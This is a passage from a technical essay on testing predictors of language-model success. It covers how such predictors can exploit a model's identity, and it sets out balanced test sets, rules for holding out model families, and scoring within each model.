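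A random choice of 100 questions would almost certainly also give each of the 18 models a different pattern of right and wrong answers. Suppose two models have the same result, right or wrong, on 90% of questions. If the questions are independent, the two match on all 100 with probability $0.9^{100}$, or about 0.00003. Even if all 153 pairs of models were this similar, the chance of any match would be at most 0.4%. Only nearly identical models would often share a pattern, since two models that agree on 99% of questions have a 37% chance of matching on all 100.

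Such near-twins may exist. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) looked at multiple-choice questions that two models both got wrong. In data from HELM, the two models picked the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. Llama 3.2 90B Vision and Llama 3.1 70B did so 97% of the time. The 97% covers only questions both models got wrong, so it isn't the chance that their right-or-wrong strings are identical, but it shows how alike two related models can be.

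Once every training model has its own pattern of reference answers, an assessor can use the pattern to identify the model. The 43,200 training cells in the HELM-Lite experiment contained at most 18 different patterns. A weighted sum of 100 inputs can produce any 18 chosen numbers, one for each pattern, provided that no pattern is a weighted sum of the others. Even logistic regression, which is built on such a sum, could therefore store a separate base rate for each training model. The penalties on large weights that Pacchiardi and colleagues used make this harder.

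They also used XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. A tree can isolate one training model by checking a few reference answers, and then branch on the question to record that model's weaknesses. A new model might end up on the same branch just because it failed the same reference question. An assessor that uses the answers this way can do as well on the training models as one that uses them to estimate ability.

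Models are even easier to identify from answers in words. Parikh (2026), in *Forty Questions*, asked 94 models for one-word replies to prompts such as "Name a sound". Parikh counted how often each model gave each reply, then assigned new replies to the model most likely to have given them.

| Number of prompts, one reply each | Exact model identified |
|---|---|
| 5 | 28.1% |
| 10 | 54.5% |
| 20 | 78.2% |
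| 40 | 92.5% |
| 96 | 98.4% |

Guessing would be right 1.1% of the time. These prompts have no correct answer, so they bring out differences in habit that right-or-wrong marks would lose. Multiple-choice letters reveal less about a model than its responses to these prompts, but more than right-or-wrong marks. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) describes agreement between final answers to shared questions as the straightforward way to fingerprint a model. An assessor that receives the options a model chose therefore has a more distinctive fingerprint than one that receives only right-or-wrong marks.

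### Recognition from writing style

A predictor that reads the model's full response can recognise the model even without any model features. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected 11,000 responses from each of five chat models and trained a classifier to identify which model wrote each one. It was right for 97.1% of the responses held back from training, compared with 20% for guessing. Among four sizes of Qwen2.5, which presumably share much of their training, it was right 59.8% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

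The clues are mostly in the choice of words. Shuffling the words of each response hardly reduced accuracy, and the first token alone gave about 50% accuracy. In a test with four smaller models, asking for plain text without formatting lowered accuracy only from 96.3% to 91.4%.

Studies differ on how well these clues survive rewriting. Sun and colleagues still identified more than 90% of responses after another language model had rephrased or translated them. *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues, 2026) identified the source of 81% of unedited responses from eight models in different families. After full paraphrasing and the removal of formatting, capitals, punctuation and the opening and closing words, the figure was still 56%, compared with 12.5% for guessing. In *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing* (2026), the accuracy of a classifier for seven models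 fell from 98.7% to 53.1% after paraphrasing and to 29.0% after a change of style. The three studies used different models and texts, so it is hard to say how much a given rewrite would hide.

All these classifiers were trained to identify models. An assessor is trained to predict success, so it will learn to recognize a model's style only if that improves its predictions. Recognizing style often helps, because models with different styles usually have different base rates of success. Rewriting the responses before the assessor receives them would make the styles harder to recognize, but it could also remove the hesitant phrasing that helps to reveal errors.

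An assessor that recognises known models may mistake a new model for one it knows. Authorship tests by Desai and colleagues show this kind of error in frontier models. Claude Fable 5.2 named the exact model for 64% of texts from three models released before mid-2025. For models released in 2026, it did so for one of 1,792 texts. When the strongest detectors failed to name the exact model, they usually named an older model from the same lab, at least for the labs they recognised.

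The detectors also confused labs. They mistook Kimi K3 for Claude, for example, although Fable 5.2 attributed 93% of texts by the older Kimi K2.5 to the right lab, Moonshot. K3's texts share some of Claude's traits, and Desai and colleagues suggest that Moonshot trained K3 on Claude's outputs. For most other open models that they mistook for Claude, the detectors cited few of Claude's distinctive traits and seem to have defaulted to a familiar lab. An assessor that made the same mistake would assume that a new model had Claude's base rate of success and its weaknesses.

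### Test sets balanced for each entity

Biologists have developed a test for reliance on base rates that doesn't require holding anything out. Ahmadian, Paoli and Montazeri (2026), in *Reliable evaluation and learning in multi-input biological association prediction*, studied predictors of whether a drug acts on a protein, whether two drugs reinforce each other in a type of cancer cell, and whether a virus infects a bacterium. They call each input, such as a drug or a protein, an entity. As with the proteins in Park and Marcotte's data, some entities appear mostly in positive examples and others mostly in negative ones.

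For an entity $v$ with $p_v$ positive and $n_v$ negative examples, the share of positives is $r_v = p_v/(p_v+n_v)$. Ahmadian and colleagues built predictors that use nothing else. The simplest looks at one kind of entity and predicts $r_v$, so it gives the same prediction for a protein whichever drug it is paired with. Another averages the shares of all the entities in an example and gives more weight to those with more positives:

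$$\hat{p} = \frac{\sum_k r_k\,p_k}{\sum_k p_k}$$

The drug-protein data contained 708 drugs, 1,512 proteins and 1,923 known interactions. Ahmadian and colleagues treated all other pairs as negatives. They first used a common test that draws equal numbers of positives and negatives but ignores how these are spread across drugs and proteins. The predictors that used only shares did about as well as MIDTI, a recent neural network for this task, and so did a predictor that ignored the drug. Precision-recall curves and measures of the top-ranked predictions didn't reveal the problem either.

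They then built test sets in which each entity has about as many positives as negatives. To measure the balance of an entity, they used its entropy:

$$H_v = -r_v\log_2 r_v - (1-r_v)\log_2(1-r_v)$$

This is 1 when half of the entity's examples are positive, 0.47 when 90% are, and 0 when all are. They averaged the entropy over the entities of each kind, with more weight for those with more positives, and then over the kinds. The sampling has two stages:

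1. Keep all positives and add the same number of negatives one at a time. Each candidate negative has a weight equal to the sum of $p_v - n_v$ over its entities, so the algorithm favours entities that still lack negatives. It recalculates the weights after each draw.
2. Improve the selection by simulated annealing, a search that makes random changes and sometimes accepts a worse result so as not to get stuck. Each step adds or removes one positive and one negative. The search maximises the entropy plus a term that favours larger sets.

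Because the procedure is random, Ahmadian and colleagues could generate many balanced sets and average the scores. On these sets, the scores of predictors that used only shares fell close to chance, and MIDTI's score dropped sharply towards theirs. The scores of all the conventionally trained methods declined as the team made the test set more balanced step by step.

The drop was smaller for pairs of drugs, where the data were already more balanced. The performance of CCSynergy, a neural network built for that task, dropped less than that of XGBoost. In all five virus-infection datasets, the simple predictors did well on the common test and much worse on the balanced one.

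Ahmadian and colleagues also found an indirect leak in MIDTI. Its original version computed drug and protein features from the full interaction table before splitting it. They corrected this before running their comparison, so the leak does not explain the drop on balanced sets.

UnbiasNet is a training method based on the same sampling procedure. It generates $k$ balanced subsets of the training data and cycles through them, using one per epoch (one pass through training). The share of positives then gives no useful signal in any epoch, and the network still trains on much of the data over time. UnbiasNet had the best scores on the balanced tests and remained competitive on the conventional ones. The method needs both balance and variety, since training on one balanced subset did worse on conventional tests and training on many unbalanced subsets helped only slightly.

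A conventionally trained network for predicting viral infections of bacteria relied mostly on features of the virus, often ones that few viruses have and that can therefore identify a particular virus. After training with UnbiasNet, the network used features of the virus and the bacterium more evenly. More of its important bacterial features belonged to cell surfaces and other structures that viruses are known to attach to.

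### Balancing a score table

In a score table, the entities are models and questions. A fully balanced test set has as many successes as failures for each model and for each question. In the small invented table from the first section, the largest such selection has six of the 24 cells:

| | Q3 | Q4 | Q6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | | 1 | 0 |
| Model B | 1 | 0 | |
| Model C | 0 | | 1 |

Model D drops out because its only success is on Q1, which can't be balanced because every model got it right. A predictor that uses only the models' base rates gives the same value to each model's success and failure here, so its AUROC is exactly 0.5. The same is true of a predictor that uses only question difficulty. A predictor that adds the two has the same average prediction for successes and failures, which tends to keep its AUROC near 0.5 in a large test set.

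Builders of assessors may prefer to balance only the models. A question's difficulty often helps predict how new models will do on it, and balancing the questions would give an assessor almost no credit for using that information.

Balancing also discards a lot of data when models are strong. A model that gets 95% of 1,285 test questions right has about 64 failures, so a balanced test set can include at most about 128 of its results. And since every model succeeds on half of its results in the balanced set, the set can't be used to check whether the predicted probabilities are correct. An assessor that rightly predicts 0.95 for most of this model's answers would look badly overconfident.

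Most importantly, a balanced test does not detect whether an assessor has memorised each model's strengths. If Model A gets 30% of law questions and 90% of maths questions right, most of its failures are still in law after balancing, and the assessor's AUROC on A is still 0.81. To remove this advantage, the test would have to balance A's results within each subject, and then within every narrower topic the assessor might have learned. Ahmadian and colleagues also warn that their data may contain other shortcuts, each of which needs its own remedy. An assessor that passes a balanced test on known models still needs a test on held-out models.

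Balancing the training data has the same limit. An assessor trained on as many successes as failures for each model could no longer improve by learning base rates, but it could still learn that A fails at law. Its probabilities would also have to be adjusted afterward to each model's real base rate, for example with that model's reference answers. ID dropout, which hides the model's identifier in some training examples, is meant to make the assessor rely less on recognizing the model.

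### When using identity is legitimate

An assessor for a fixed set of known models should use information about those models. A company that runs five models and has thousands of graded answers from each wants the best predictions for those five. If one of them is bad at law, the assessor should predict that it will fail on legal questions. Xiao and colleagues found that their predictor became less accurate when they removed the models' names. They also point out that reward models, which score answers during the training of other models, normally have no information about which model wrote an answer and so can't use that model's past record.

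Ahmadian and colleagues similarly concede that a protein's share of positives can be a biological fact, since some proteins do bind to many drugs, and they recommend their balanced test as an addition to conventional ones. However, they note that a predictor that relies on this share will miss the exceptions, such as the few drugs that bind to a protein with hardly any known partners. An assessor that relies on base rates would similarly miss a strong model's rare failures, which may be the ones its users most need to know about.

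A base rate helps someone choose between two models for a question, but it doesn't help someone who has already chosen a model decide which questions to withhold from it. Zhou and colleagues found a similar difference with certainty, which was better at showing which questions a model would find hard than at picking the right answer to a given question. They therefore used the certainty at the start of a response to decide how many answers to generate, and the certainty near the end to weight the votes between answers. Compared with always generating 256 answers and taking the majority, this cut the number of generated tokens by 82.4% and raised accuracy from 78.71% to 79.54%.

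Relying on a model's identity becomes a mistake when the assessor's builders claim more than their split tested, for example by presenting a test on models seen in training as evidence about language models in general.

Even a claim about known models depends on each name continuing to refer to the same system. Parikh used the one-word replies to check 96 services that together offered 13 open models through OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to language models. The replies matched the advertised model for 92 of them. One service that advertised Llama 4 Maverick was running Gemma 4. Settings also varied under the same name. Of 15 services for DeepSeek V4 Flash, 11 had the model reason before nearly every reply and three never did. An assessor given only a model's name would make the same predictions for all 15.

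## Choosing which models to hold out

A held-out model can still be very similar to a model in the training data. Developers often release a model in several sizes and update it within months, and other companies fine-tune it, which means training it further for their own purposes. These versions tend to make the same mistakes. If one version is in the training data and another is in the test set, the assessor can use what it memorised about the first to predict the second. Its test score then measures only how well it predicts models closely related to those in its training data.

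### How far relatives share errors

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* covers 71 models on HELM and 349 open models on a Hugging Face leaderboard. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 42% of the time on average, compared with 13% for random choices. The study also estimated how much each shared trait adds to a pair's agreement, in percentage points:

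| Trait of the pair | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Same developer | +6.6 | +2.2 |
| Same base architecture | +7.6 | no consistent data |
| Both one standard deviation more accurate than average | +5.0 | +13.5 |

The last row is the sum of the study's three accuracy terms. Related models share errors, but so do accurate models from different developers, and on HELM accuracy mattered far more than the developer. The study reports similar results for all agreement, including agreement on right answers. According to the study, *Great Models Think Alike* (Goel et al., 2025) used a different measure of similarity and also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

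If strong models fail on the same questions regardless of who built them, an assessor can learn this pattern from the strong models in its training data and apply it to a new strong model. Similarity within a model family helps only if the training data includes another model from the new model's family.

Models from the same developer don't always share weaknesses. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) tests whether models can spot grammatical errors in 30 languages. Linguists wrote the sentences, each of which had to mislead at least two of five models: Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-4o, Llama 4 Maverick, Grok 4.1 Fast and DeepSeek V3.1. This selection was bound to lower those five models' scores, and it might also have lowered the scores of other models from the same developers.

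To find out, Burkert and colleagues tested one model family at a time. For Meta, they kept the 2,196 of 3,000 sentences that had misled at least two of the four models from other developers, so Llama's mistakes played no part in the selection. They rescored every model on this easier subset and compared the average gain of Meta's models with that of all the others. The scores are Matthews correlation coefficients, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

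| Family | Extra gain when its own model had no part in the selection |
|---|---|
| Meta | +0.113 |
| DeepSeek | +0.069 |
| xAI | +0.068 |
| Google | +0.022 |
| OpenAI | −0.014 |

Leaving Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek V3.1 out of their families' averages changed the results little. The gains were then 0.116 for Meta and 0.058 for DeepSeek. Grok 4.1 Fast was not among the scored models, so the whole xAI effect came from Grok 4.20 and Grok 4.3. The Google effect was smaller than the sampling noise in a single model's score, and OpenAI's models gained slightly less than the rest.

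OpenAI's scored models include GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, which came out long after GPT-4o and may no longer fail on the same kinds of questions. Age doesn't explain the Google result, because Gemini 3.1 Pro is close in version to Gemini 3 Flash. An assessor's builders can run a similar check by training it with and without models related to a test model, then comparing how much its performance changes on that model and on unrelated test models.

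### Four rules

Each of the following rules for choosing test models supports a different claim about the assessor.

| Rule | What a good score supports | Cost in data | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random models | Predictions for more models like those in the table | Only the test models | Relatives end up on both sides |
| Whole families or developers | Predictions for a model line the assessor has never seen | The whole family and any model linked to it | Requires knowledge of ancestry |
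| Release date | Predictions for the next releases | Every model after the cut-off | Mixes new versions with new families |
| Ability | Predictions for models stronger than any in training | The strongest models, and often a band below them | Weak relatives of the test models stay in training |

The validation models should follow the same rule as the test models. Under the date rule, for example, they should come out after the training models and before the test models.

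### Random models

Choosing the test models at random uses the data most efficiently, but it nearly always leaves relatives of the test models in the training set. If 20% of the models go into the test set, a test model with $k$ relatives in the table has a probability of about $0.2^k$ of having none of them in training, which is 4% for two relatives and 0.16% for four.

*SimBA* (2025) used 80% of its models to train predictors that estimate a model's scores on many datasets from its scores on a few, and tested them on the other 20%. One predictor, based on nearest neighbours, estimated a model's scores from those of the most similar training models. Its error was negligible on both HELM and MMLU when it had the new model's score on just one dataset. If the training set included relatives of the test models, some of this accuracy may have come from them. Measuring how much would require a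 test on model families absent from the training set.

### Whole families

*Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how much related data can contribute to forecasts, using training runs instead of finished models. Its benchmark, TEA LEAVES, contains 682 real runs. A forecaster gets the first 20% of a run's curve, such as its falling loss, and settings such as the learning rate, then predicts the rest of the curve. Researchers often launch runs in sweeps, which are groups that vary only a few settings. A sweep is therefore comparable to a close model family, and the project that published the sweep is comparable to a developer.

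The skill score is $S = 1 - R$. Here $R$ is the forecaster's error divided by the error of simply repeating the last observed value, averaged over runs with a geometric mean. A perfect forecast scores 1, and repeating the last value scores 0. Zhao and colleagues trained three predictors on past runs and tested each of them in three ways on 300 pretraining and fine-tuning runs:

| Predictor | Same sweep in training | Sweep held out | Whole source held out |
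|---|---|---|---|
| NCPL, a neural predictor built for scaling laws | 0.79 | 0.28 | 0.46 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Average shape of past curves | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.58 |

When NCPL was trained without runs from the same sweep, its error rose from 21% to 72% of the error from repeating the last value. LC-PFN, a curve fitter that uses only the start of the run, had an error of 62% on the same measure. All three trained predictors beat LC-PFN when they were trained on runs from the same sweep but did worse than it when they weren't, so someone who relied on the easier test would have picked the wrong forecaster for a new sweep.

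NCPL seems to improve when the whole source is held out instead of just the sweep, but Zhao and colleagues attribute most of this difference to randomness in training. For three of the five groups of test runs, the training pool contained nothing from the same source, so the two versions of NCPL trained on identical data and differed only by chance. When Zhao and colleagues averaged the two versions' errors on those groups, the gap nearly vanished, with overall skill at 0.37 without the sweep and 0.39 without the whole source, both still far below 0.79.

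Of the other two predictors, the nearest-neighbour method got worse at each step, but the average-shape method recovered from 0.50 to 0.58 when the whole source was held out. One group of 100 fine-tuning runs may explain this. They all came from one sweep, which also supplied 69 of the 71 relevant training runs. Holding out that sweep left both methods only two runs to learn from, and their error on the group was more than twice that of repeating the last value.

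Removing related runs also removes a lot of data. NCPL lost 1,654 of the 2,017 runs available for training and validation, or 82%. The drop in skill therefore reflects both the loss of related runs and the loss of training data in general. Builders of assessors can separate the two effects by training another version on a random subset of the full data that is the same size as the reduced set. If that version still predicts well, the drop came from losing the related runs.

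Holding out families can also make almost no difference. In *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026) predicted a model's average score on a benchmark from its answers to a tenth of the questions. Their method picks questions that each indicate the overall score well but overlap little with one another, then fits a regression that can weight pairs of questions as well as single ones. They trained the method on 30 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard and held out one of five families (Qwen, Google, IBM Granite, Meta's Llama and 01.AI) in each repetition.

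The typical error (root mean square) was 1.90 percentage points on a mixed set of test models and 1.92 on new families. Kendall's τ, which measures how well the predicted ranking of models matches the true one, fell from 0.81 to 0.80. Both settings used 30 training models, so a smaller training set can't have affected the comparison. The uncertainty was larger for new families, at about ±0.18 points. Some other methods did noticeably worse on new families, including one based on item response theory, whose error rose from 2.33 to 2.61.

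This result doesn't show that an assessor would do equally well at predicting success on single questions. A family may be unusually bad at one topic and unusually good at another. These differences partly cancel in an average over thousands of questions, but not when the assessor predicts each question separately. The family labels may also have been too narrow. They seem to be the names of the organisations that published the models. If so, another company's fine-tune of Llama could have stayed in the training set while Meta's own models were in the test set.

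Holding out a larger family leaves fewer models for training the assessor. Qwen accounted for up to 59 of the leaderboard's 448 models, or 13%, and each of the other four families for about 4%. Builders can hold out each family in turn, which tests the assessor on every model but requires retraining it for each family.

### Stronger models

The small invented table from the first section shows why it is hard to predict a stronger model's successes from weaker models' results. When the weaker models all fail a set of questions, their results don't distinguish the questions a better model could answer from those it couldn't. Suppose the two weakest models, C and D, are in the training data and the strongest, A, is the test model. The share of training models that got each question right is 2/2 for Q1, 1/2 for Q2 and Q6, and 0 for Q3, Q4 and Q5. Model A gets everything right except Q6. A predictor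 that uses these shares ranks Q6 above three of the five questions A got right and level with a fourth, for an AUROC of 0.30. Adding the second-strongest model, B, to the training data raises the AUROC to 0.60.

The same weakness appears in real benchmark data. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, tested 11 methods of predicting benchmark scores on 19 benchmarks. All the methods relied on the test models being similar to the training models. When the test models were stronger than the training models, the methods did much worse, and few beat the simplest estimate, which is a new model's average score on a random sample of questions.

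Bowyer and colleagues measured this by drawing their 30 training models from the weaker half of the leaderboard and testing on the strongest 30%. The table gives the typical error in percentage points. The ability test used seven benchmarks and the family test used six, so each has its own baseline.

| Method | Mixed models (7 benchmarks) | Stronger models | Mixed models (6 benchmarks) | New family |
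|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected questions and regression | 1.93 | 11.36 | 1.90 | 1.92 |
| Item response theory | 2.35 | 4.28 | 2.33 | 2.61 |
| Average of a random sample | 3.54 | 3.82 | 3.51 | 3.34 |
| AIPW | 3.02 | 3.57 | 3.04 | 3.06 |

The method that did best on mixed models and on new families had about three times the error of a plain random sample on stronger models. The share of pairs it ranked in the wrong order also rose from 8% to 24%. Training on the weakest 70%, which leaves no gap below the test models, still gave an error of 8.58 points. The average absolute error in the harder test was 10.54 points, close to the root mean square of 11.36, which suggests the predictions for most of the strong models were off by a similar amount. They were probably too low, since the method already tended to underestimate the best models in the mixed test.

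AIPW, or augmented inverse propensity weighting, is the method that Zhang and colleagues proposed for this situation. It starts from the new model's average on $n$ randomly chosen questions out of $N$, and corrects for the sample being easier or harder than the rest:

$$\hat{s} = \bar{s}_{\text{sample}} + \frac{N-n}{N}\left(\bar{g}_{\text{rest}} - \bar{g}_{\text{sample}}\right)$$

Here $\bar{s}_{\text{sample}}$ is the new model's average on the sample, and $\bar{g}$ is a regression's average prediction for it on each set of questions. Suppose the model gets 80% right on a sample of 100 out of 1,000 questions. If the regression predicts 78% on the sample and 74% on the rest, the estimate is 0.80 + 0.9 × (0.74 − 0.78), or 76.4%.

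The regression is fitted to the new model's own answers and uses the other models' results only as inputs. The new model's answers therefore determine the overall level of the predictions, and the weaker models' results only help to estimate which questions are harder. This explains why AIPW still works when the new model is much stronger. But its advantage over the random sample was only a quarter of a point in Bowyer and colleagues' test, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped. Zhang and colleagues also call the gains modest, and conclude that benchmark prediction fails where people most need it, on new models of unknown ability.

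The ability rule is the most direct way to detect this failure. Its drawback is that it removes the strongest models from training, and the split used by Bowyer and colleagues also leaves the middle 20% of models unused. Builders who intend to use an assessor on future frontier models should run this test even if they will train the final version on all their models.

### Later models

Splitting by release date comes closest to how people use an assessor, because they train it on existing models and apply it to later ones. Later models are usually stronger, and many are successors to models in the training data, so a date split tests the assessor on roughly the mix of models that users will encounter. A good score could still come mostly from familiar model families, so builders should report separate scores for later models with and without relatives in the training data.

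The date rule removes the most recent models from the training data, and these are probably the most informative about the next ones. It also tests the predictor on only one period. Builders can repeat the test with several cut-offs, each time training on everything before the cut-off and testing on the next few months. The rule must use the model's release date, since a grading team may add an old model to the table late. Even a release date can mislead, because a company may publish a new fine-tune of a two-year-old base model.

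Zhao and colleagues ran a test of this kind by fine-tuning a small language model, Qwen3.5-2B, on past runs and testing it, unchanged, on 129 runs that new owners had created later. Its skill was 0.72, compared with 0.69 and 0.61 on the original pretraining and fine-tuning runs. LC-PFN scored 0.64 on the later runs, near its usual 0.62, so those runs were probably not much easier to forecast. The fine-tuned model's training data had already excluded the sweeps in the original test, which may be why its skill did not drop on the later runs.

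### Unknown and mixed ancestry

To hold out a family, builders must first decide which models belong to it. Zhao and colleagues grouped runs by name where they could. They removed the random ending from each name and replaced every number with a placeholder, so that runs differing only in learning rate, size or date got the same name. For sources without informative names, they compared the runs' settings, ignoring those that a sweep usually varies. They also kept runs together if one had resumed or branched off from another. Grouping the largest source's sweeps more coarsely hardly changed the results, with the nearest-neighbour method scoring 0.55 instead of 0.57.

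Models can be grouped the same way. Removing version numbers and sizes from model names puts most of a developer's line in one group, and fine-tunes can be added to the group of their declared base model. Configurations of one model with different temperatures or reasoning settings also belong together. M-GATE, for example, has 82 configurations of only 53 models.

Judging whether closed models are related requires indirect evidence. Burkert and colleagues measured how many characters each model's tokenizer fits into a token, the unit in which a language model reads text. The results for Mistral's models and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 were identical in every language, which probably means their tokenizers share a lineage. This is only a hint that the models themselves are related, since one developer can adopt another's tokenizer. Models with different tokenizers can also belong to the same family,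 because Anthropic and Alibaba both changed tokenizers between generations.

Shared errors are more direct evidence that two models are related. On HELM, Google's Text Unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 both failed about 22% of the questions, and they chose the same wrong option on all but about four of those roughly 3,100 questions (99.87%). *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found no public statement of a link between the two models, but a builder should still keep them on the same side of the split. The level of agreement required to group two models should rise with their accuracy, because accurate models agree more even when they are unrelated. Grouping models by their errors uses test results, but it makes the test harder and so doesn't favour the assessor.

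Distillation, training a model on a stronger model's outputs, can link two model families. If Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on Claude's outputs, as K3's writing style suggests, K3 is linked to both Moonshot's and Anthropic's models. Grouping all linked models would then merge the two families, and a few more such links could put most of the models in the table into one group.

Deciding which models to exclude separately for each test loses less data. Suppose a table of 30 models has five Claude models and three from Moonshot, including K3. To test on Claude, the builders remove the five Claude models and K3 from training, which leaves 24. To test on Moonshot, they leave K3 out of both training and testing, test on the other two Moonshot models, and train on the remaining 27.

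When the evidence is unclear, treating two models as related is safer, because a missed link can inflate the test score, while a mistaken one reduces the training data. Some links will probably still be missed. After building their data, Zhao and colleagues found 22 training records with ties to test runs, but retraining without them changed skill by at most 0.022.

### What an assessor already knows about a model

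None of the four rules controls for what an assessor learned in pretraining. Many assessors are fine-tuned language models, and their pretraining text may include leaderboards, reviews and complaints about other models. If the assessor receives the name "Llama 3.1 405B", it may use what it learned about that model's strength and reported weaknesses, even though the model was held out of the fine-tuning data, so the test partly measures the model's reputation.

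Using a model's reputation to predict its success is not a leak if the model has been public for a year, because the assessor would also have that information in deployment. But a model released next month has no reputation yet, so testing on famous older models would overstate how well the assessor will predict the success of new ones.

Builders can test an assessor on models released after its pretraining data ends, which rules out that the data included those models' results. This requires knowing the cut-off date, which developers don't always publish. Zhao and colleagues checked whether language models forecast older runs better than newer ones and found no detectable relation. But the knowledge cut-offs of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna are undocumented, so the check couldn't show whether their training data included the older runs.

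The alternative is to replace names with neutral labels such as "Model 17" in both training and testing. Other details in the description need the same care, because a parameter count of 405 billion or an exact release date can identify a model as surely as its name. A record of which reference questions a model answered correctly is safer, because pretraining text is unlikely to contain that exact pattern next to the model's name.

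Testing the assessor with and without model names shows how much it depends on them. Zhao and colleagues ran a similar test on 232 community training runs, deleting every field that identified the base model, datasets, reward functions, algorithm or framework. The errors of GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Opus 5 changed by at most 4%, which was within the uncertainty. However, most of these runs were obscure, and a language model has probably read far more about well-known chat models. If accuracy on a held-out model drops without its name, the assessor could have been relying on what it knew about that model, or on the name's resemblance to those of related models in the training set. Holding out the whole family makes the second explanation much less likely.

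## Scoring a test on held-out models

Even when the training data includes no relatives of the test models, a single score for all their results can hide a model-specific shortcut. Builders can expose the shortcut by scoring each held-out model separately and by comparing the assessor with baselines that lack the information it is supposed to use.

### Scores within each model

If a test covers eight held-out models, the builders should compute AUROC and calibration error for each model, average each metric across the eight, and report the pooled figures beside the averages. If the pooled AUROC is much higher than the average, much of the pooled score comes from differences in the models' base rates. If it is lower, the assessor ranks each model's questions better than it ranks the models against each other, perhaps because it underestimates a strong new model.

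Pooling results across models can hide calibration errors completely. For example, an assessor might predict a 0.7 chance of success for every answer by two models, one of which gets 90% right and the other 50%. If both models answer the same number of questions, the pooled success rate is 70% and the pooled calibration error is zero, even though the error for each model is 0.2.

Medical statisticians face the same problem when patients come from several hospitals. Van Klaveren, Steyerberg and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing discriminative ability of risk models in clustered data*, predicted deaths after brain injury for 2,081 patients in 35 European centres. The concordance index was 0.80 over all patients, but it varied widely between centres, with the middle half of centres ranging from 0.70 to 0.81. They recommend scoring within centres when doctors use the predictions to choose among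 patients in one centre. A user deciding which questions to give to one model faces a similar choice.

The weights in the average matter too. Weighting all centres equally gave 0.75, but weighting them by statistical precision gave 0.84, because a few centres dominated the result. Five models from one family can dominate a test of an assessor in the same way. If the claim is about new families, the builders should average within each family first and then across families.

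A predictor's AUROC is noisy on strong models because they have few failures. If the true AUROC is 0.70, the standard error is about 0.03 for a model that fails 64 of 1,285 questions and about 0.07 for a model that fails ten. For a model with no failures, the AUROC is undefined. Builders should therefore report the number of failures beside each score.

Some models are also harder to predict than others, whatever the assessor. Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore calculated how often each candidate assessor beat the others on each validation model, and chose among the candidates by their average win rate rather than their average AUROC.

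### Wrong level and wrong pattern

An assessor can misjudge a new model's overall level of success, or it can misjudge which questions the model will get right. A constant shift can repair only the first error. The shift adds the same number $\alpha$ to the log-odds of every prediction $p$:

$$\log\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \alpha + \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

This multiplies all the odds by $e^\alpha$ and keeps the new predictions $p'$ between 0 and 1. In the invented example below, two new models each answer 100 questions in three subjects. The assessor makes the same predictions for both, and the shift triples the odds ($\alpha = 1.10$).

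| | Law | History | Maths | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prediction | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Prediction after the shift | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Model E's success rate | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Model F's success rate | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.72 |

The assessor predicted the right pattern across subjects for Model E, but its predictions were too low, and the shift reduces the calibration error from 0.22 to zero. For Model F, the shift corrects the average but leaves the law prediction 0.40 too low and the maths prediction 0.40 too high, so the calibration error falls only from 0.38 to 0.27. The shift doesn't change the order of the predictions, so the AUROC stays at 0.72 for E and 0.28 for F.

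The shifted predictions for F have a Brier score of 0.28, which is worse than the 0.20 from predicting 0.72 for every question. *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi et al.) makes this comparison easier by using Winkler's score, which rescales the Brier score so that a perfect assessor gets 1, always predicting the model's average success gets 0, and anything worse is negative.

Builders can estimate the shift from the new model's reference answers by choosing $\alpha$ so that the average prediction on those questions matches the share the model got right. With 100 reference answers, an error of several points may remain. Estimating $\alpha$ from the test results would be invalid, because it would make the level look right for any assessor. Reporting the calibration error before and after the shift separates the two kinds of error.

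Statisticians call $\alpha$ "calibration in the large". They often also estimate a slope, which multiplies the log-odds. A slope of 1 is ideal, and a slope between 0 and 1 means the predictions are too extreme. In the example, the slope is 1 for Model E and −1 for Model F, where the assessor predicts the reverse of the actual pattern. *Prediction models for clustered data* applies both measures to 1,458 new patients of 19 anaesthesiologists who had treated none of the patients in the development data. It lets the intercept and slope vary between anaesthesiologists. A test of an assessor could let them vary between models in much the same way.

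### Baselines

A within-model AUROC of 0.75 means little without a simpler predictor's score on the same models and questions for comparison. The baselines below are ordered by how much information they use, from least to most.

| Baseline | Can it rank one model's questions? | What beating it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate of the training models | No | The assessor has some information about the new model or the questions |
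| New model's base rate, from its reference answers | No | The assessor knows more than the model's overall level |
| Question difficulty, from the training models | Yes | It knows more than which questions most models find hard |
| Assessor trained on pooled results without model features | Yes | The model features help on an unfamiliar model |
| Assessor trained on the reference answers alone | Yes | Other models' results help to predict this one |
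| Specific assessor with full data | Yes | Pooling is at least as good as collecting thousands of answers from the new model |

The first two baselines have an AUROC of 0.5 within each model, so beating them on AUROC alone doesn't prove much, and the comparison should also include the Brier score. *Beyond Scores* (2026) reports average AUROCs between 0.77 and 0.86 for 41 models when it estimates their abilities on one benchmark and predicts their answers on another. Its trivial baselines, including one based on accuracy, all score about 0.5. A baseline that predicts question difficulty would be harder to beat.

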